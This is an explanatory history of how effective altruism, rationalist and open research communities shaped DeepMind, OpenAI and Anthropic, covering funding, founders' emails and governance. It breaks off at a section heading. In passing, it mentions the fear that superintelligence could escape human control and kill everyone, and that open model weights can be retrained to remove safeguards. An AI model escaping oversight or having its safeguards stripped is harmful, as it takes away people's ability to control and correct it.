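# How AI companies grew out of the effective altruism and open research communities

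## What are the effective altruism and open research communities, and what did they want from AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. It grew out of moral philosophy at Oxford in the late 2000s. Open research communities are groups, often of volunteers, that do AI research in public and release their code, data or models. They took their habits from open-source software and, around 2020, turned to the large language models that a few companies were building in private. People from one or both communities went on to found, fund or staff some of the best-known AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

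### From giving pledges to AI risk

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, Oxford, decided in 2009 to give a large part of his income to effective charities. Friends and colleagues wanted to do the same, so that November Ord, his wife Bernadette Young and William MacAskill, another philosopher, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income. Sixty-four people joined within a year, according to Giving What We Can's *Our history*. At the time, the group focused on poverty in the developing world, as shown in *Giving What We Can*, a case study from the Research Excellence Framework, Britain's assessment of university research.

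The careers charity 80,000 Hours started in October 2011 to consider whether giving is the best thing a person can do, which a pledge to give a set amount leaves open. The *Timeline of effective altruism* records that a month later, the directors of the two organisations decided to choose a name for the wider movement by vote.

MacAskill's early career advice was "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job and donating the money. The journalist Karen Hao goes through his arithmetic in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her critical book on OpenAI. In a 2013 paper, MacAskill supposed that a high earner could pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the donor would otherwise have joined. Donating would then do twenty times as much good as working for that charity. He also supposed that half of what the donor would have achieved there would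 have happened anyway, which doubles the ratio to forty. Hao calls these numbers arbitrary, and the result does depend on them, especially the factor of ten. The calculation also assumes that good charities need money more than people. Where skilled people are scarce, direct work can do more good than donating, and AI risk looked like such a field. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, only a few dozen people worked on it full time in 2017, but more than a thousand did by 2025.

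EA's way of ranking problems led it from malaria to AI. Its founders favoured problems that are big in scale, tractable (a little money or time goes a long way) and neglected by others. They measured scale by expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. This measure gives great weight to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A project with one chance in a thousand of preventing eight billion deaths has an expected value of eight million lives, not counting the generations who would otherwise never exist. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the very long-term future matter most, do count them, which makes the total enormous. In a 2018 TED talk, MacAskill named three priorities: global health, factory farming and existential risks. The last group included rogue AI, pandemics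 and nuclear war.

That reasoning puts AI on the list, but ranking it near the top also requires some claims about the technology. Around 2019, Open Philanthropy, the EA-aligned grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, set up a team to examine those claims. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that the team's shorthand for its hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Any one of these could be false on its own, and the case for working on AI now is much weaker if powerful AI is a century off or likely to turn out well by default. A standing objection to the method is that large enough stakes outweigh almost any improbability, so funding decisions end up depending on guesses nobody can check.

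Effective altruists came to prioritise AI gradually. In 2015, global health and poverty clearly ranked first among their causes. Pedersen and Moss analysed about 1,850 responses for *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* and found that about 70% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, roughly the same share as for global health and poverty. How involved people were in EA predicted their priorities better than any demographic trait did. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged, who preferred to help people alive now. Presumably the highly engaged are the ones who change careers, so the people who joined AI companies may have cared more about AI than the average member.

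Respondents split into two clusters, one for longtermism and one against. One reader of the results argued that many people in EA fear harm from AI within ten years and don't need to appeal to the far future to justify that fear. The survey team answered that people who rated AI highly also gave almost twice as much to the "longtermist" category. But the questionnaire's definition of that category included global catastrophes, so someone worried only about people alive today could have chosen it too.

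EA took much of its worry about AI from the rationalists, a community of bloggers and forum users interested in clear reasoning. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), a sceptical account by someone close to the community, traces its growth from the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006–07 to a "powerhouse institutional landscape". Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for that blog, founded the forum LessWrong and worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field of AI safety to these two men. Bostrom held that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or catastrophically, so work on aligning it with human values had to come first. Yudkowsky came to argue that any superintelligence built with current methods would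 escape control and kill everyone. A follower of Bostrom could therefore join a careful AI company with a clear conscience, which is much harder to justify on Yudkowsky's view.

### The open research ethic

The open research groups began with a dispute over access to AI models. In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors, and let outsiders use it only through the company's interface. That July a group of mostly amateur researchers and software engineers formed EleutherAI to build a public equivalent. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) explain in *EleutherAI* that the volunteers wanted people to be able to use, study and scrutinize such a model, partly so that its dangers would not stay "hidden behind closed doors".

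The open research ethic has older roots in academia. Phang and colleagues cite the forty machine-learning researchers who resigned from the editorial board of a paid-access journal two decades earlier and backed a free one. They also drew on the Linux model of software development, in which anyone can read the code, report a fault or submit a fix. In AI, this means publishing a model's training data, code and parameters (its "weights") so that others can replicate results instead of relying on a company's claims.

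Groups differ in how openly they work. EleutherAI held nearly all its discussions on a public chat server. BigScience, which also released a large model, coordinated through an invitation-only workspace, and LAION, known for its image datasets, did much of its research on a private server before making it public. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that when a group works in public, volunteers drift away and better-funded laboratories can take an idea and publish first.

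The distrust of companies is partly scientific and partly political. A researcher who can only send questions to a model and read its answers cannot examine its inner workings, and the company can alter or withdraw the model at any time. The political objection concerns who makes decisions about the technology's future. EleutherAI considers the technology both promising and potentially dangerous, so it rejects leaving those decisions to the employees of "a handful of companies that develop them for profit".

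Many in EA would accept most of that. Both communities thought large models might be dangerous, and both wanted people outside the companies to be able to study them. They disagreed about whether publishing a powerful model's weights is a safe way to allow this. Nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, and anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Publication can also speed up the race between developers, a risk that Hao says the safety forums called "acceleration risk". Defenders of release reply that secrecy leaves the same capability with a few firms and stops independent researchers from finding the models' faults.

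The case for releasing a model depends largely on what it adds to what people can already get. Releasing a model weaker than those already on sale helps researchers a good deal and would-be attackers little. The case is much weaker for a frontier model that can do things no public system can. The two sides also disagree about whether to fear strangers who can download a model more than a company that has a monopoly, and experiments can't settle that disagreement.

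The two communities' concerns overlapped. EleutherAI discussed AI alignment and existential risk from the start, which its members say set it apart from BigScience and LAION. Phang and colleagues write that they carefully considered the release of major models but could not scrutinize every conversation on an open server as closely, so they relied on community norms instead. EleutherAI now works on safeguards that survive further training of open-weight models, which suggests that its researchers take the objection seriously.

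### The price of taking part

Both communities then ran into the cost of compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that less than a decade ago, an academic could afford the handful of graphics chips needed to train a language model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. The volunteers who set out to match it had formed their group because companies controlled the models, but they still trained their own on companies' hardware. By early 2022 they had reached 20 billion parameters, a record for a public English-language model, with money and machines from supporters that included CoreWeave, Stability AI and Google's TPU Research Cloud.

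People worried about existential risk faced the same obstacle. If the most capable systems were the dangerous ones, they needed access to those systems to study the danger. Hao cites estimates that funding for EA-backed AI safety research rose above $100 million in each of 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that training GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million. Philanthropy on that scale could pay for researchers and institutes but hardly for a frontier laboratory. People who wanted to work on the largest models could join a company that had them, or start their own and find investors.

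### What academic studies found

Most academic work on these communities covers AI safety more than the open research groups. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the fullest account. It examined how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself through web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It concluded that overlapping groups interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. Members of this community had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas were regularly heard there.

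*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and draws from it a warning about monoculture, because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. The design suits a question about how a culture works, but it is less useful for judging whether this culture is unusually closed, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately excluded parallel communities, including the "AI ethics" researchers who study present harms such as bias.

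Roytburg and Miller make that comparison. They gathered 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Ethics researchers were only slightly less insular than safety researchers, with 68.2% of their collaborations inside their own camp, compared with 73.5% for safety researchers. Insularity on this measure is therefore not unique to people close to EA. One weakness of the map is that it labels researchers by counting keywords, and by that count 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record. It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the argument about AI risk takes place.

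*Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers and found that 72% dealt with three technical subjects: interpreting models' internals, attacking models to expose faults, and training them to behave well. Catastrophic risk, the field's publicly stated reason for existing, hardly appeared. The researchers may have other motives, or they may see this work as the practical way to prevent catastrophe, but their papers don't show which. Interviews might, but *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed only people who already found existential risk at least somewhat plausible.

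### Four ties between a company and a community

A company can be tied to either community in four ways. Its founders may share the community's beliefs. They may be members, meaning they have taken the pledge, worked for its organisations or joined its projects. The company may have money from the community's donors, and it may recruit staff from the community. Each tie requires separate evidence: what the founders wrote at the time, records of pledges and jobs, accounts of who invested, and the careers of employees.

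People often have one of these ties without the others. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she kept meeting people in EA-branded clothing who liked the community but disagreed with some of its ideas. She also described computer scientists who took grants from the FTX Future Fund, the EA-inspired fund of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, without asking what lay behind the money. DeepMind's founders started their company in 2010, before the movement had voted on its name, so any belief they shared with it didn't come from membership. Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 is a clear case of recruitment, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic's founders thought in 2021. One team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to build up the AI safety field, according to *The case for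 AI safety capacity building work*, but a grant for training researchers is different from a stake in a company that hires them.

Critics who treat these ties as one draw conclusions that the evidence for any single tie does not support. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization", citing its chief executive's early membership, and predicts that its stock market listing will bring EA billions. This infers the character of a whole company, and what other people will do with their money, from one man's membership. In the interview with Hendrix, Torres, a philosopher and former member of these circles, went further and said that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all emerged directly from "TESCREAL", an acronym for a bundle of futurist ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism and EA. Torres makes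 a good point that the hope of profit does not fully explain why people founded companies to build human-level AI when few investors took the idea seriously. But the term is so broad that it covers almost anyone who thought seriously about the subject before 2015, so it does not separate pledged members from people who read science fiction.

The confusion also explains how EA can attract opposite accusations. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that American defence officials attacked EA in September 2026 as a threat to the country's dominance in AI. The officials had EA's beliefs about extinction in mind. Two months later, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) faulted the movement for being too close to AI companies.

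Anthropic's ties to these communities have also changed over time. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community and many from EA, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). The company now has more than 5,000 staff, and several prominent safety figures publicly broke with it in the run-up to its November 2026 listing.

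## How did worry about AI risk help to start DeepMind and OpenAI?

DeepMind and OpenAI were both founded partly out of fear that machines would overtake human intelligence and that this could end in disaster. Shane Legg was the DeepMind founder who wrote most openly about the danger, and people who shared his interest in the subject led the company to its first big investor. OpenAI's founders made safety part of their case for starting it. They also feared that Google, which by then owned DeepMind, would be first to build a machine more intelligent than humans. Organised effective altruism became involved with both companies later.

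### A thesis on superintelligence

Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, wrote his doctorate on a theory of perfectly intelligent machines. The theory began in the 1960s with Ray Solomonoff, who found a method that quickly learns to predict any sequence of data with a computable pattern behind it. In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter, who later supervised Legg, extended this from passive prediction to agents whose actions affect what they observe next, as a chess player's moves do. No other agent can match Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, in every environment and outperform it in at least one. But AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. In *Machine super intelligence* (2008), Legg examined the limits real computers face in approximating such an agent, and asked whether the wider implications of superintelligent machines deserved more study.

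After finishing his thesis, Legg won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize, according to the notice for a later talk with the same title as the thesis, *Machine super intelligence*. The Singularity Institute was the earlier name of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By the time of the talk, Legg had a research post at University College London. The last question on his outline was whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea.

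In an email interview in 2011, soon after DeepMind's founding, he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, barring war or disaster. He ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He guessed that the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

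By then Legg was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the technology he feared. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Legg thought that requiring researchers to prove AGI safe first created a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how such a system would work, so he expected abstract analysis of its safety to stay shaky until they had a more concrete understanding. One reader objected that understanding a system is different from building it, and that researchers could study the possible designs, verify that some are safe and only then explore those. If Legg is right, people worried about AI have a good reason to work at the frontier, but that reason mostly disappears if the objection holds. Legg also warned of an arms race if companies or governments began to "secretly panic" about AI.

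### Finding a backer

Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a games designer. After closing his game studio in 2005, he took a doctorate in neuroscience because he wanted to understand the brain before trying to build AI. The two founded DeepMind in November 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis since his school days. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation based largely on anonymous sources, the company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, with no mention of the danger of AI.

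Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley billionaire, was one of the few investors who took AGI seriously in 2010. He funded the Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of runaway machine intelligence. Hodson reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that his talk there in August 2010 was a pretext for getting a minute with Thiel. A *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, gives Legg more of the credit. In that version, Legg brought Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The two accounts are compatible. If the second is right, Yudkowsky, who later argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, helped one of the first companies pursuing it find funding.

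Fear of AI doesn't explain Thiel's investment, though. He put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that Hodson says DeepMind raised. At the 2009 summit he had told the audience that he feared a robot uprising less than a long wait for the Singularity, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. People worried about AI and people impatient for it attended the same events, where DeepMind could raise money from either group.

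Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds through his fund. Some accounts name him alongside Thiel as a founding backer, but Tallinn has said that he did not take part in the first round. His fund ended up with about 1% of the company, worth some $6 million at the price Google later paid, but too small a stake to give him much say over it. He was clearly afraid of AI. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, recalls sharing a taxi in 2011 with Tallinn, who rated his chance of dying in an AI-related accident as high as that of dying from heart disease or cancer.

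### The sale to Google and the ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. Hodson puts the return to Thiel and other early investors at 5,000%, which would have turned Thiel's £1.4 million into about £70 million.

Accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed the sale. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's biography describes growing money trouble. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream, and Hassabis disliked spending time on fundraising. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. It seems unlikely that games could have covered DeepMind's later costs, since in 2017 it spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million overall.

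Hassabis wanted Google to fund DeepMind without controlling it. According to one of Hodson's sources, DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London, in the year before the sale. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created, so that Google could not take it over alone. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not name the members or answer detailed questions about the agreement, so outsiders have been unable to check how much power the board had.

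The agreement Hodson describes protected a technology that did not yet exist but left the parent company in control of DeepMind's budget. Hodson gives health care as an example of pressure on DeepMind's independence. Suleyman had set up a health division in 2016, with an independent panel to review its work, and had signed agreements with four large hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division and merged DeepMind's into it.

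DeepMind's managers spent years seeking a more independent structure. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), they proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the negotiations in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work, a very different arrangement from a board that included the founders.

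In April 2023 Google responded to OpenAI's ChatGPT by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The merger ended DeepMind's campaign for autonomy. Hassabis led the merged unit until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026).

None of this shows that Google misused DeepMind's technology. Hodson, writing five years after the sale, found that Google had so far interfered little. But the founders' leverage came mainly from staff loyalty and good publicity, and neither gave them a legal right to leave.

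### "Someone other than Google"

DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 frightened people who distrusted Google, and they started OpenAI as a rival. The founders' emails became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a case that went to trial in 2026. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator (YC), wrote to Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. Altman said he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the field's top fifty people. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get startup-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

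In June Altman sent a fuller plan. The project would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern it: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, so Altman had the movement's richest donor in mind from the start. But Moskovitz was one of several billionaires on the list, and by November the planned board consisted of Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google, with two outsiders to be added later.

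Altman's emails to Musk from the time are better evidence of his motives than later interviews, but they were also a sales pitch. Musk feared AI, so Altman had good reason to stress safety when asking for his help. Still, Altman also published blog posts on AGI that year, and both men had read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Altman's concern about AI risk was probably sincere, though it was also useful to him.

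Musk feared Hassabis in particular. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He later said OpenAI grew out of late-night arguments with his friend Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. By Musk's account, Page did not take AI safety seriously and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. This is mostly Musk's version of events, and it favours him, but his colleagues shared some of the fear. During a quarrel over a for-profit arm in 2017, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they too worried that Hassabis might create one. They made the same argument against giving Musk control.

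Altman's case depends on his first premise, that nobody can stop AI. If that is true, a careful developer that reaches the front may make the outcome safer. But a new competitor can also make every other developer hurry, which is the arms race Legg had warned about. Signs of such a race appeared on 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched. That morning, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, the founding team's salaries rose from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk told Brockman to do whatever it took to hire the best, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

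### Why a nonprofit?

OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit with no duty to earn financial returns. In the launch text and in private, Altman and Musk said this would let the technology belong to the world, free the researchers from investors and give recruits something that Google could not. Wojciech Zaremba, a founding team member, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, according to Brockman's notes on pay. When rumours of DeepMind's counteroffers spread, Altman reported that the team was saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

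OpenAI's legal structure was less settled than the announcement suggested. In November 2015, three weeks before the launch, Musk objected to the draft structure and wrote that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders. Under Altman's draft, the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

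Musk worried more about OpenAI's funding than about the form it took. Brockman had planned to announce $100 million, which Musk thought would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. Musk told him to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI's need for computing power was also already drawing it towards a large company. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of compute over three years for $10 million. In return, OpenAI would also test Microsoft's software tools, give feedback and promote them to other developers.

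### What "open" meant to the founders

OpenAI's early statements about openness were based on the idea of a balance of power. In his draft for the launch announcement, Musk wrote of spreading AI "as broadly as possible" as an extension of individual human wills. Brockman explained the reasoning to a Wired fact checker in March 2016, saying that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check. The argument depends on defence keeping up with attack and on no single system suddenly pulling far ahead.

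On 2 January 2016, an acquaintance of Musk, whose name is redacted in the court documents, wrote that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. He linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex that considers a "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly improves from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Sutskever replied within an hour of Musk forwarding the message. He agreed that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He therefore thought OpenAI should start sharing less as it neared its goal. He took the company's name to mean only that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured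 sharing everything in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup" to Sutskever's message.

OpenAI therefore never shared the ethic of groups such as EleutherAI, which valued open data, code and parameters for their own sake. Within a month of the launch, OpenAI's founders had agreed to publish less as their models improved. That weakens the charge that OpenAI's later secrecy betrayed a promise the founders had all believed in, but it doesn't mean they were candid. Brockman did tell Wired that OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology, but recruits and donors who read the launch announcement could not have known that the co-founder in charge of research valued openness partly as a way to hire.

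### Open Philanthropy buys a seat

EA money reached OpenAI in March 2017, fifteen months after the launch. Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for the grant in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). It would give OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee the work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal.

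Open Philanthropy wrote that the partnership was a more important reason for its grant to OpenAI than anything the money would pay for. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the field and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment and on future policy problems. Open Philanthropy described itself as willing to spend a lot on a relatively small chance of very large impact.

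Open Philanthropy had at first disagreed with OpenAI about openness. It thought that spreading AI widely might reduce the risk, but that institutions might also need to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 OpenAI was saying publicly that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns, and Open Philanthropy no longer saw any clear disagreement. OpenAI became more attractive to its EA funder as it moved away from the openness that the open research groups would later want.

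The grant page also disclosed close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers can discount the grant's reasoning because of these ties, but they can't tell from the disclosure whether Open Philanthropy would have given $30 million to strangers with the same plans.

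Within weeks, Hoffman (2017) criticised the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Because $30 million was only 3% of the billion dollars behind OpenAI, he reasoned that OpenAI must be getting something else from the deal, most likely an endorsement. In his view, people deciding where to give would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and conclude that it was a safety organisation. By his count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

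Commenters pointed out that pledges are not cash, so $30 million might matter a good deal, and that OpenAI already had famous founders and little need for anyone's endorsement. Hoffman replied that either the money helped OpenAI grow, which he thought would increase the risk, or it did not, and Open Philanthropy had harmed its reputation. This is a good argument, but it leaves out what Karnofsky might achieve as a director. If he changed important decisions, the board seat could outweigh both harms.

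The debate returned years later, when critics asked what the board seat had achieved. A defender of the grant, who had reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". OpenAI already existed when the grant was made. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would have raised money from investors sooner, or its first donors would have given more. A critic replied that few people had claimed OpenAI needed the grant to start. The worry was that the grant gave OpenAI more money on better terms, and so sped up progress in AI.

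Another critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn, supposing for illustration that each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. A $30 million grant would give a laboratory with no other money about a 26% chance of at least one success. If the laboratory could already afford a hundred draws, the grant would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. The grant's effect therefore depends on how much other money OpenAI could have raised. The defender thought it could have raised plenty, and he hoped that the grant had slowed things down.

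The defender said that Karnofsky had used the seat to make room for safety and governance concerns and to press the leadership to think about them. Another participant recalled a colleague saying that the seat had led to positive changes that confidentiality agreements kept her from describing. That may well be true, but outsiders can't assess it. The right question is still whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, which Open Philanthropy had planned to ask at renewal.

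### Beliefs, membership, money and staff

Shared belief is the strongest of the four ties at both companies, and it is older than the effective altruism (EA) movement. Legg won his prize about a year before Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can. The big EA funders took up the subject later still. In its first review of the subject, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the charity evaluator GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew, described it as one "that we have not previously examined". Legg, Tallinn, Musk and Altman got their concern from futurists, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, or from their own reading and research, and so did many of the people who later made AI an EA cause.

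Membership is the weakest tie between the two companies' founders and effective altruism. There is no good evidence that DeepMind's three founders, or Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, took the Giving What We Can pledge or worked for an EA organisation. Legg's prize links him to Yudkowsky's institute, but the institute belonged to the related rationalist community, and the prize did not make him a member. DeepMind also took on Bostrom as an adviser to the ethics unit it set up in 2017, three years after the sale.

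DeepMind's early funding came mostly from a futurist who wanted AI sooner, with a small share from Tallinn, until Google began paying for everything. OpenAI received a large effective altruist grant, but only after it had its founders, its name and a billion dollars in pledges. The grant bought a seat on OpenAI's board, which was much more control than Tallinn had at DeepMind.

By 2017, OpenAI was tied to effective altruism through its staff. Amodei and Christiano were doing research there while advising its effective altruist donor, though neither had been a founder.

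## Why did a group leave OpenAI to found Anthropic, and what part did effective altruism play?

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI around the end of 2020 with nearly a dozen colleagues, and in 2021 they started Anthropic as a competitor. Several former employees say that the group distrusted OpenAI's leaders, above all on safety. Other accounts stress OpenAI's direction after it took money from Microsoft, or years of quarrelling among its executives. Some of the founders had gained mutual friends and a way of thinking about doing good from effective altruism (EA). EA alone doesn't explain the break, because OpenAI kept ties to it too.

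### Distrust of OpenAI's leaders

Nolan, who spoke to former employees for Fortune in November 2026, reports that the group left mainly because its members felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking AI safety seriously enough. They also did not trust those leaders to control such a powerful technology. Some of the former employees said personal conflict between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part.

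In *Gods and Demons*, Hao connects the worry about safety with distrust of Altman. She writes that Amodei objected to Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and to his apparent compulsion to tell people whatever would win their agreement, and that they discovered too late that he had misled them. Many executives behave this way, but Amodei saw it as a danger to humanity because he took seriously the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation.

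Keach Hagey, a biographer of Altman who writes for the Wall Street Journal, gives an example in an account of the split that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026. After Elon Musk left OpenAI in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman promised that they wouldn't be. Amodei then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if they ever thought he was doing a bad job. This looked like a broken promise to Amodei, but Altman may not have seen a contradiction, since being able to dismiss a chief executive is different from running the company.

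Amodei had also become unusually secretive. The Information, an American technology news site, described his precautions in a profile that 凤凰网 published in Chinese translation as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies. While OpenAI still encouraged its staff to share research publicly, he pushed for reviews of "information hazards" and made much of his team's code and many of its chat channels private. These habits suggest that his fears were real well before he had a rival company to promote. They also gave his team a lot of control over its own work, which colleagues outside the team may have resented.

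Most of the evidence for this account comes from people who left or who sympathise with them, and Altman's response to the charges is largely missing. Anthropic also benefits commercially from the account. Hagey reports that people inside Anthropic describe its brand as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and that Amodei has compared OpenAI to a tobacco company.

### Direction after Microsoft's investment

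The Financial Times published one of the first explanations for the split in May 2021. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the split, and reported that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. *Anthropic AI*, a page of research notes by Matuschak, quotes the report.

According to The Information's profile, Amodei's safety team worried before OpenAI had begun to train GPT-3 that the model might reach the level of AGI, and their concern delayed Microsoft's investment by months. GPT-3 turned out to be nowhere near AGI, but the episode shows that the safety staff had real influence at OpenAI in 2019.

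Hagey recounts that in his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that sorted AI companies into two types. "Market companies" such as OpenAI expected to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good company" would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo is good evidence of his reasons because he wrote it at the time, although only Hagey's summary is public and she doesn't explain what the percentages measure. It shows that he objected to the balance of OpenAI's work rather than to selling products as such.

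The Amodeis gave a milder explanation in an interview in March 2022. Dario said that at OpenAI they had been making a "focused bet" on scaling plus safety inside a larger organisation, and had concluded that it would be great to have an organisation devoted entirely to that bet. Neither criticises OpenAI in the passages Matuschak quotes, though they were running a young company by then and had good reasons to be polite.

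Microsoft's investment explains what the two sides disagreed about better than it explains when the group left. Amodei stayed for more than a year afterward, and during that time he asked for and received a promotion.

### Quarrels over power and credit

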